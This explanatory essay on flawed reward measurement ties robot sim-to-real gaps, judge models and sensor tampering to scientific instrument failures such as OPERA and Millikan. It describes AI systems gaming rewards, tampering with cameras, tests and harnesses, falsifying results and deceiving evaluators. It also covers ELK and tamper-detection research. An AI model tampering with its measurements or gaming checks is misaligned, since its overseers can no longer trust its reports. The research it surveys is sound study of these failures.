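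In recent work, the gap between simulated and real performance can be fairly small. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, describes ReSkill, a system that rebuilds each real task in simulation and develops a program there. Across eight tasks, the programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. The survey also notes that researchers rarely measure whether a success in simulation carries over to the real world.

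### Fitting, randomising and training on hardware

The most direct remedy is to measure quantities such as friction, mass and delay on the robot and set the simulator's constants to match. If the simulator's equations are also wrong, developers can train a second model to correct its predictions. Li and colleagues describe SimEX, a system that corrects its simulator with a few physical trials and learns tasks such as folding a towel with about ten minutes on the real robot. However, different constants can fit the same data. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block across a table, where the resistance could come from a heavier block or from more friction. A simulator with the wrong combination of mass and friction could match every recorded push and still make wrong predictions when the robot lifts the block.

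Domain randomisation takes a different approach. Developers vary the simulator's constants from trial to trial and train one policy to do well on average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi, \xi)\,]$$

where $\xi$ stands for one setting of the constants and $p$ for the range from which developers draw them. Suppose an honest gait covers 5 metres whatever the constants are, while a trick covers 20 metres when the ground has a particular stiffness and otherwise goes nowhere. In a single simulator with that stiffness, the trick wins easily. If the stiffness varies so that the trick works in one trial out of ten, it averages 2 metres and training favours the honest gait. The trick would have to work in more than a quarter of the trials to win. The same logic explains why, in the experiments with planted flaws, models dropped the word "python" when it fooled the checker only half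 the time.

Randomisation can't remove an error that every version of the simulator shares. Varying the friction of the floor would not have stopped Kadian's simulated robots from sliding along walls. Randomisation also protects less if a policy can work out which version it is in, as some methods deliberately allow, because it could then use the trick in the versions where it works and walk normally in the others. Even so, Aljalbout and colleagues say randomisation contributed to some of the field's best-known results, including a drone that beat human champions at racing.

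The remaining option is to train further on the robot itself. Li and colleagues describe a controller for robotic endoscopy that looked sound when researchers replayed recorded data, then failed in all 16 physical attempts. A coding agent revised the program using people's judgements of the physical outcomes, and over four generations the program's successes rose from 2 to 17 out of 21 attempts.

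The physics is correct on real hardware, but someone or something still has to score the result. In another experiment, a robot arm learned to pick up and place objects using rewards that a model called RoboReward assigned from camera images. Its success rate rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when people gave the rewards. Training on one device can also fit a policy to that device's quirks. Lehman and colleagues recount how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell two signals apart. The circuit did this perfectly, but it relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip and worked only at the laboratory's temperature.

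### Learned simulators

Developers increasingly replace hand-written physics with a world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after each action. The network can learn from recordings of real robots, even about things that are hard to describe in equations. The predictions of one such model, *PlayWorld* (2026), correlated at 0.88 with the success rates of real robots.

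World models also tend to show tasks succeeding when they would have failed. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared several models' predictions with a conventional simulator on 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The older models overestimated the worst policies most. A line fitted to their results implies that they would show a policy with a true success rate of 10% succeeding about 18% of the time, but would be off by only about one percentage point for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time. DreamTrue's own model cut the average error from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. Even when success rates match, the failures may differ, so *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether a world model also reproduces the ways in which a policy fails.

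These mistakes matter more when a policy is trained on the world model's predictions. Each predicted image becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so errors build up, and *WoVR* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to exploit them. *WoVR+* (2026) reviews several defences, such as keeping the predicted sequences short or updating the world model as the policy changes.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, tried reducing the reward for predictions that look unreliable. A second network compares each short stretch of predicted video with the robot's actions and gives it a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1. Training then uses

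$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

where $R$ is the original reward and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. On two tasks with a physical humanoid robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 before this training and 29 with WoVR. With so few trials, the lead over WoVR could easily be chance. The network that detects hallucinations is also another learned measurement, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its score does not guarantee physical validity.

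### A robot that moves well and does the wrong job

A policy that depends on errors in a simulator's physics fails as soon as it runs on a robot. Kadian's sliding policies stopped at the first wall they touched, however well they had scored in simulation. But this failure appeared only because someone ran the policies on a robot. Running a policy in the real world also exposes only mistakes that affect how well the robot physically performs, so a robot can carry out the wrong job flawlessly.

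*CriticHack* (2026) reports an example of this, in which a simulated robot learned to open a particular drawer using rewards from Robometer, a model that judged camera images. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but its rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, only the success rate rose significantly. RoboReward, the judge from the robot-arm experiment above, had the same effect as Robometer.

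Opening the wrong drawer became more common because most failed attempts barely got started. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for opening the right drawer, 0.6 for the wrong one and 0.1 for never reaching a handle. If two attempts out of eight succeed, one opens the wrong drawer and five never reach a handle, the average score is about 0.36. A method such as GRPO therefore reinforces opening the wrong drawer, which scores well above average, even though the judge correctly scores the right drawer higher. It would penalize the wrong drawer only after the policy had improved enough to raise the average above 0.6. Robometer also often got the ranking itself wrong, scoring a success above a wrong-object failure only 37% of the time, according to Li and colleagues.

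The effect reappeared on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer. This takes the same grip and pull as opening the right one, so the movement itself succeeds. An observer who counted how often a drawer opened would see only improvement. To notice the problem, they would also have to record which drawer opened.

Counting successes can also hide how the robot achieved them. In one benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of trials. The definition of success may also be faulty. An audit of seven simulated benchmarks found 22 bugs, including a check that counted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin.

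Developers can look for such errors before training if they know which wrong outcomes to compare. *CriticHack* scored the untrained policy's attempts at a stacking task and predicted which of three arrangements of objects would lead Robometer to reward stacking the wrong object. After training, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

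## Sensors and records a learner can tamper with

The judge that rewarded opening the wrong drawer received accurate camera images and misread them. A learner can also earn undeserved reward by controlling what a camera records. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated claw was meant to grasp a ball while a person judged it on video. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The camera worked correctly, but a second one at the side would have shown that the claw wasn't holding anything.

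A learner tampers when it changes the sensor, record or code that produces a measurement without changing the thing measured. The claw would have tampered if it had replaced the camera's feed with a recording of a successful grasp, and a coding model tampers when it edits its tests. Extra cameras help less against tampering, because a learner that can replace one feed may be able to replace them all.

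### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an agent would do if it could rewrite everything it observes. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an action and a program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives only the result. At first the box passes observations on unchanged.

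They compared four idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which differ mainly in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives as part of each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by observations, as early as possible | Produces the observations that count as success |
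| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence it can easily predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds its observations rule out | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent will use the box if it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Trying the box earns more than $P$ on average, and ignoring it earns less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will use the box whenever $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. If honest work earns 0.5 on average, that threshold is two thirds.

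The knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone, because it can't learn anything about the outside world from the output of its own program. Suppose eight worlds are still possible, all of them contain a box, and the next genuine observation would rule out four. A faked observation would rule out none. But this agent would also have no particular reason to do the job its designers wanted.

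The prediction-seeking agent is a difficult case for the belief–value argument. Its only aim is to predict correctly, which is supposed to keep its beliefs accurate, but it makes its predictions correct by cutting itself off from the world. Accurate prediction keeps an agent's beliefs accurate only if the agent can't choose what it will have to predict. A language model's initial training meets this condition because the text is already fixed, so the model's predictions don't change what comes next.

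*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a different remedy, defining what an agent wants in terms of its model of the world rather than its observations. An agent that wants the ball to be in its grip gains nothing from a faked picture of a grasp. This requires an accurate model, but an agent without one would fail in simpler ways, such as by mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

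### Points 18 to 20 of "AGI Ruin"

In points 18 to 20 of the list that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to give a system such a goal by training it on rewards.

Point 18 is that no sensor reliably measures whether an output was aligned. A system can raise a reward signal that people generate by doing what they want, but it can get the same number by deceiving them, corrupting them, or replacing them with something else that sends the signal. So even a system that learned to want exactly what the signal rewards would not have learned what its designers intended.

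Point 19 generalises this to every input. Training can reward functions of sensor data, but Yudkowsky knows of no way to use it to direct a system's goals at particular things in the world. In his webcam example, nobody can name a function of the webcam's picture such that every world producing the right picture is safe for the people outside its view.

Point 20 concerns human raters, whose errors are regular enough to describe compactly. The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes their mistakes, and a system that learns the ratings perfectly also learns which outputs will cause those mistakes. Sycophantic models, for example, appear to have learned that raters like agreement.

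The cases in earlier sections make it hard to dispute that a reward signal can differ from what it is meant to measure. Yudkowsky's conclusion that a powerful system optimising the signal would kill its operators requires two further assumptions. The system would have to pursue the signal itself, or something close to it, and be capable enough to seize control of the signal. He allows that a system could by accident end up with goals about the world instead, as humans partly do, but objects that developers have no method for choosing what its goals are about.

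### Learning from rewards that may be corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out what an agent can learn when the reward it sees may be wrong. Their agent moves among a finite set of states. It always sees correctly which state it is in, but it sees the reward

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward in state $s$ and $C_s$ is whatever corruption occurs there. One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1.

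Regret measures an agent's performance by how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knows the truth from the start. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, no strategy has a worst-case regret below half that of the worst strategy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot sees a reward of 1 for showering and 0.2 for baking cakes. In one world, both numbers are true. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 0 for showering and 0.8 for baking, but corruption makes the robot see the same numbers. Its experience is identical in both worlds, so it must behave identically and can never learn which world it is in. If its true reward per step is r in one world, it is 1 − r in the other.

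Everitt and colleagues show that even when only a few states have corrupted rewards, an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. So if a robot's reward sensor gives a wrong reading in the shower, no observation from anywhere else contradicts it.

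Learning becomes possible when the agent can find out about a state's reward from a different state. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the sensors are corrupt in at most one.

- If each room gives information only about itself, the robot might see 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 if the first room is corrupt, or 0 and 0 if the second is.
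- If the robot observes "0 for the first, 1 for the second" from both rooms, any other answer would require both to be corrupt. The true rewards must be 0 and 1.

If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward when it can observe that reward from more than $2q$ states, because the correct observations will outnumber the wrong ones. A single observing state is enough if designers have made sure it is safe from corruption. For example, it could be a laboratory where a person carefully evaluates what the robot did elsewhere.

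The guarantee depends on the limit $q$. If the person in the kitchen and everyone else the robot asks share the same mistake, they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, without such a limit, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is consistently corrupt.

A partial remedy for agents with no second source of information is to pick at random among the states with high observed reward instead of always taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, the average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

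Everitt and colleagues assumed that the robot sees its state correctly, so the theorem isn't evidence that beliefs are safer than rewards. The result does resemble the belief–value asymmetry, since the robot can learn exactly where the shower is and what happens there without learning whether standing in it is good.

### Asking a model what the camera missed

A model that predicts a tampered sensor's readings may contain information that the people watching the sensor don't have. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), made this into a research problem. In its running example, an AI system operates a vault that holds a diamond and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. If a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the model may correctly predict that the camera will still show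 the diamond because it has taken the screen into account. The problem is how to train the model to report the screen.

Rewarding correct answers to questions that people can check may not make a model answer other questions honestly. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that this training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents about the vault, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the cameras would conclude. While the cameras work, both say that the diamond is safe and receive full reward. Once the screen is up, only the direct translator says that the diamond has gone.

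ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the problem as unsolved in the worst case. For every training strategy ARC had considered, it could describe a model that would give plainly bad answers despite having the information to give good ones. ARC added that such situations might or might not arise in practice.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that gives feedback only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is never wrong during training. This is the third premise of the belief–value argument applied to honesty, since a score can't separate two reporters that give the same answers. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so an honest agent may still be the more likely result. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings.

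Their example of a weather reporter shows how the answer that earns the most reward can differ from the agent's own best estimate. The agent answers questions using a station's measurements and learns that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If developers check its answers against another station, a capable agent stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from its other measurements. If they checked the answers against the jammed gauge, "no wind" would score best, even though the agent would know the reading was meaningless.

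### Looking for tampering inside a model

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets that let researchers test the problem. One puts the diamond in a short Python program, where the vault is a list and a "robber" and a "protector" run code that may change it. Three measurements then record the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one example the diamond is gone, but a rock of equal hardness remains and altered code reports the expected shine and word. Another dataset contains stories about an AI system that has a profit target and sometimes plans to fool its auditor with a forged bank website.

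A detector trains on two groups of examples. In the trusted group, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted group, they sometimes don't, and the detector isn't told which examples are fake. Roger and colleagues tested each detector on pairs of new examples in which every measurement was positive, one genuine and one fake. A detector's score was how often it rated the genuine example higher, so guessing would score 50%.

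One of the better methods uses failed tampering to detect successful tampering. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, then applies the probe to cases where they all agree. This could work if successful tampering leaves traces similar to those of tampering that fools only some of the sensors.

This method did best on the stories but was still far from perfect. A classifier trained on the true answers was nearly perfect on them, so the distinction could be learned, but it was hard to learn without those answers. Four methods clearly beat the simple ones on the diamond programs. None made much progress on a dataset of wrong programs that passed their tests. Roger and colleagues considered this dataset the closest to a problem developers would soon face. They wrote or generated all the tampering themselves,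 so the benchmark doesn't show what an AI system would do if it learned to tamper through training.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests looking for a change in the reason behind a prediction. Normally, a model predicts a steady picture of the diamond because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the picture stays the same but that explanation no longer holds. A detector that noticed this change could raise an alarm without recognising the particular trick. ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and expected explanations for large models to be hard to find.

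Later experiments have had some success at extracting knowledge that a model does not state. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which simple probes recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both from the model's internals and from its outputs alone. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues then trained models to act on a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective methods involved writing the opening words of a response and letting the model continue.

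These results show that others can discover what a model knows even when it denies knowing it. But the researchers had planted each secret, so they could tell whether a guess was right. People looking for an unknown kind of tampering would have no known answer to check their guesses against.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) aims to improve the training itself. It trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, labels the quality of each, and then prompts the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model has to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator used in training, which is also where the human simulator and the direct translator would begin to give different answers.

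### What happens to the tamperer's beliefs

To fake a reading on purpose, an agent needs to know how the sensor works, which reading counts as success, and that the reading would otherwise be worse. For example, a thief who thought a vault was already empty would have no reason to put a screen in front of its camera to hide a theft.

A tamperer must know more to get past better checks. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) considers an attacker who controls some of the sensors that count pedestrians in a city. The most dangerous attack makes the false counts agree with one another, as though an imaginary crowd were moving through the streets. A detector that checks only for statistical irregularities will miss it. To produce such counts, the attacker needs a good model of how real crowds move.

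Deliberate tampering therefore corrupts the agent's reward but not the beliefs it relies on to tamper. The result even confirms those beliefs, because the agent predicted that covering the lens would raise its score and the score rose. A commenter on ARC's announcement of its report similarly argued that the model knows about the tampering because it caused it, and had to reason about the sensors to predict the result.

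Tampering can also arise by trial and error, without the agent understanding what it is doing. Africa and Ting tested a very simple case in which language models graded their own work and received the grade as their reward. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured against reference summaries, stayed near 0.05. With an outside score as the reward, accuracy reached about 0.20. The model could write down a high grade without an accurate picture of anything. Once nearly every summary received full marks, training on the reward could no longer improve the summaries.

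So tampering can stop a learner from acquiring a skill even without giving it false beliefs. Mistral-7B inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. When the models graded themselves but the outside score set the reward, they inflated their grades less, though they remained overconfident on summaries.

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent needs to fake only its reward and can still receive other information from the world. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents lose far more because they have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them to the world. In a version where the world can alter an agent's code, the reinforcement-learning agent has a strong reason to watch for threats, because losing its program would end its reward. But an agent that cares only about survival may stop exploring in some environments. It could then keep track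 of the dangers it knows about but never discover that something else had changed.

Current training looks much more like the case where only the reward is corrupt. A language model can't alter the text it learns to predict. A coding agent that edits a test still sees the instructions, the program and any error messages, and the score usually goes to the training software, not the model. Training a robot's policy inside a learned simulator comes closest to replacing every input. The developers supply the artificial images, and the policy may never have had an accurate view of the world to compare them with.

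Agents that improve themselves could blur this distinction. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that rewrite their own harness, the surrounding code that gives a model its tools and checks its work. Each round inherits the changes from the last, so tampering can persist and accumulate. An agent that falsifies a test result may know it is false, but a later version that finds the result in the records may believe it.

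## Faulty instruments and theory-laden observation in science

Scientists also rely on records that may be false, even when nobody has tampered with them. A physicist compares a theory with the world only indirectly, through a pointer reading, a photograph or a computer file that depends on a chain of equipment and assumptions. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how much scientists can conclude from such records.

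### Duhem's problem

In 1906 the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that nobody tests a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction $O$ from a hypothesis $H$, a physicist also needs background assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$, including some about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, logic gives only this:

$$\neg O \;\Rightarrow\; \neg H \,\vee\, \neg A_1 \,\vee\, \dots \,\vee\, \neg A_n$$

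Duhem argued that when an experiment contradicts a prediction, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (reprinted with Gillies, 1995, *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*).

Duhem didn't think that every choice was therefore equally good. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan defends Duhem's remark that pure logic is not the only rule for judgement, and objects to treating whatever is logically possible as reasonable. One way to choose which assumption to reject is to compare how likely each was to be false before the experiment. Suppose a physicist thinks there is one chance in a million that a particle can travel faster than light, and one chance in a hundred of an unnoticed timing fault that would look the same. If the particle then seems to travel faster than light, the odds are still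 10,000 to 1 in favour of a timing fault. The same reasoning would protect a false theory that she trusted too much, so she still has to look for the fault.

### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

Physicists faced this choice in September 2011. The OPERA experiment had timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, over about 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.44 milliseconds to cover that distance. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*, reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, a lead of about 18 metres. This lead was about six times the combined uncertainty.

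The team had checked many of the background assumptions. Surveyors had measured the distance to within 20 cm, which light covers in less than a nanosecond. Swiss and German metrology institutes had checked the link between the clocks at the two sites. The result rested on 16,111 detected events and didn't differ significantly between day and night or between seasons. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 were evidence against the result, because they had travelled at the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, but they had much lower energies.

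None of these checks could detect a delay that affected every event equally. An 8.3 km optical fibre carried the time signal from the surface to the detector's master clock. The team had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 and 2007, by two methods that agreed. When they measured it again in early December 2011, the delay was 73.2 nanoseconds longer. By mid-February 2012 they had traced the difference to a badly connected optical cable. Less light was reaching the device that converted the light pulse to an electrical one, so the electrical signal took longer to reach the level that triggered the clock. The clock started late and recorded each neutrino as arriving too early.

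The team also found that the master clock ran slightly fast, which made some arrival times up to 74 nanoseconds too late and partly offset the first error. After they corrected both faults, the neutrinos' lead was 6.5 nanoseconds, well within the uncertainty.

The team noticed the longer delay less than three months after the announcement and found the cause after about five, but the fault was much older. Muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, sometimes cross OPERA and then a neighbouring detector 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' recorded times had jumped around August 2008 and jumped back when the team reconnected the cable. So the original calibration was probably right when the team made it, and evidence that it was out of date had been accumulating for three years in records collected for another purpose.

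### Whether theory shapes what scientists see

The philosopher Norwood Hanson argued in 1958 that seeing is "theory-laden", meaning that what people observe depends partly on what they already believe, even when their instruments work. Thomas Kuhn, another philosopher, developed the idea in 1962, using an experiment in which people were briefly shown trick playing cards. When the card was a black four of hearts, they reported an ordinary card.

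The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) describes how Arthur Worthington, who began drawing the splashes of falling drops in 1875, drew them as symmetrical. When he switched to photography in 1894, his photographs showed that they were irregular. He then found that some of his old drawings also showed irregular splashes, which he had dismissed as accidents.

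Observation depends on theory even when an instrument records it. A thermometer reading is evidence about a patient's fever only if certain beliefs about thermometers are true. Still, the historical record suggests that results can count against a theory, which would be impossible if theory shaped them completely. The chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed about whether oxygen existed, yet they recorded the same water levels when they tested gases in a tube. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites the philosopher James Woodward's useful test of whether an experiment could have contradicted the theory it assumed. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, he assumed that charge comes in equal units, but his apparatus could have shown that it doesn't.

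A simple blind test can reveal that observers' expectations influence what they report. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants reported faint flashes on a screen, apparently from particles knocked out of silicon and other elements, while Ernest Rutherford's laboratory saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited and secretly switched the equipment between normal operation and a setting in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both settings.

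### The electron's charge after Millikan

Millikan's measurement is the usual example of expectation distorting later results. He watched tiny charged oil drops move through air between two metal plates, with and without a voltage. The speed at which a drop falls gives its size, and the change in speed when the voltage is on gives the electric force. Both calculations need $\eta$, the viscosity of air (its resistance to flow). The drop's calculated radius is roughly proportional to $\eta^{1/2}$, and the force to $\eta$ times the radius, so the calculated charge varies as

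$$e \propto \eta^{3/2}$$

In Millikan's oil-drop experiment, using a value for the viscosity of air that is 0.4% too low makes the calculated charge of the electron about 0.6% too low, and measuring more drops does not correct the error. According to NIST, Millikan's figure for viscosity came almost entirely from one of his students, who had made a subtle experimental error. Millikan's final value for the charge, published in 1917, was too low by more than fourteen times its stated uncertainty.

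The physicist Richard Feynman told a well-known story about the measurements that followed Millikan's. In the version that SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) quotes, each new value was a little higher than the last, because physicists looked harder for a reason to reject a value far above Millikan's than one near it. SciPython also collected the published values. The table leaves out review articles and takes Millikan's uncertainty from NIST, since the uncertainty SciPython gives is about five times wider.

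| Year | Experimenter | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drop | 1.5920 ± 0.0007 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-ray | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 1.6028 ± 0.0008 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-ray | 1.6030 ± 0.0010 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drop | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 |
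| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drop | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 |
| 1937 | von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 1.5998 ± 0.0017 |
| 1939 | Dunnington | X-ray | 1.6019 ± 0.0001 |
| Today | | Fixed by definition | 1.6022 |

Feynman was right about the viscosity, but the table shows no long, gradual climb. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) lists only the values from 1928, 1929 and 1931 alongside his story, and those do rise in order. But that rise took three years, ended slightly above today's value, and came from a new method. Physicists used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal, and from this they calculated the number of atoms in a standard quantity of matter. They then took the total charge needed to deposit that quantity by electrolysis and divided it by the number of atoms.

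Physicists at the time knew they had two conflicting values. DavePhD, a contributor to a question-and-answer site who rejects Feynman's account, quotes a 1935 review in which the values differ by more than 7 parts in 1,000. Jesse DuMond was a graduate student in Millikan's department when the dispute began. He recalled in *Pilgrims' Progress in Search of the Fundamental Constants* that Millikan defended his value by arguing that X-rays sampled only the surface of a crystal, where the spacing might be unusual. This was another case of Duhem's problem, because Millikan blamed an assumption behind the rival method. DuMond and his colleagues ran experiments that ruled out this explanation, and in 1936 Millikan told him that the oil-drop value would have to change.

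Some bias may still have occurred. Wadlund's value is within 0.03% of Millikan's, but it is below today's value by more than four times its stated uncertainty. That could be an honest mistake, and published values don't show what data anyone discarded. Millikan did discard data. In his notebook for April 1912, he wrote "Publish" beside one drop, then "Won't work" after calculating an unexpected charge from it. He wrote in his paper that he had reported every drop from 60 consecutive days. The discarded drops don't explain his low value, though, because the wrong viscosity also affected the drops he kept.

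In *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Jeng gives a better example of the bias that Feynman described. It involves measurements of the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property with a value of about 2. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas expected 1 and in 1915 got 1.02. Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

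Jeng also describes a remedy, blind analysis. William Fairbank's group seemed to have found particles with one third of the electron's charge, based on measurements of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328. The group then added a secret random number to the raw data and removed it only after finishing the calculations. The new results were +0.189 and +0.253, which fitted no major theory.

### The experimenter's regress

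The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that attempts to check an instrument can be circular. His main case was Joseph Weber, who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves with large metal cylinders. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. To know which detectors worked, they had to know whether there were waves to find, but they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Perovic (2017) explains in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* that Collins thought only an agreement reached outside the experiment could end the regress.

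Allan Franklin disagreed, arguing in work that includes *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999) that physicists can calibrate a detector by giving it a substitute signal of known size and checking whether it responds. Weber's critics sent pulses of energy into their own detectors and found that their method of analysis picked up the pulses better than his did. Collins had anticipated this answer. Calibration assumes that the substitute resembles the real signal, and Weber could say that real waves might have a different form.

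Franklin accepts that calibration gives no guarantee, but there was other evidence against Weber. He had reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another laboratory's, but the two recordings were actually four hours apart because of a mix-up over time zones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin also considers the case unusual, because in most experiments nobody seriously doubts that the substitute signal is adequate. The notes also quote Collins as saying that there was never any doubt about when one laser he studied was working. The regress is therefore most serious when people have no other way to recognise success.

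Early thermometer makers had no reliable thermometer to check their instruments against. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how they solved this problem. They could mark the levels of a liquid at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the gap evenly. But the marks in between would be correct only if the liquid expanded evenly with temperature, and nobody could test that without a thermometer. Liquids differ in how they expand, so a water thermometer marked this way would read about 28°C when a mercury one read about 50°C.

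Chang answers that people improved their standards in stages, without ever having a perfect one. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that some liquids rise as things get hotter. Instruments based on these liquids proved more consistent than the feeling, so people used them to correct it. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, but the instrument gives the same reading each time.

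In the 1840s Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He assumed only that an object has one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred air thermometers. His test could rule out a type of thermometer, but agreement didn't prove that air thermometers were accurate, because they might all share an error.

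### Reward code as an instrument

A test suite is based on a theory of what correct code is, much as a thermometer is based on a theory of how liquids expand. For example, the three tests in the letter-removal task in effect relied on the assumption that the letter would never appear more than twice.

Duhem's problem applies when a program fails a test, because the error could be in the program, the expected answer, the software that runs the comparison, or the assumption that the program should handle that input. The audits of answer checkers and Python tests showed that the checker is often at fault. A physicist who gets a surprising reading can suspect the instrument, but an ordinary training update changes only the learner, even when the checker is wrong. The designer therefore has to examine the checker separately, usually by reading a sample of cases where the two disagree.

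Scientists' methods for testing instruments also work for reward code. Running programs known to be right or wrong through a test suite calibrates it and gives an estimate of J. Like Chadwick's trick with the screen, *ImpossibleBench* makes honest success impossible and counts the successes that still occur. Regnault's test can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer, because when two configurations of the same answer checker give different verdicts, at least one must be wrong.

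### Where the analogy weakens

Training an AI system on a flawed measurement can produce a policy that exploits the flaw, because training selects for whatever scores well. A flawed instrument in the natural sciences doesn't usually have this effect on what it measures. OPERA's loose cable, for example, added about the same 73 nanoseconds to every measurement without changing how the neutrinos behaved.

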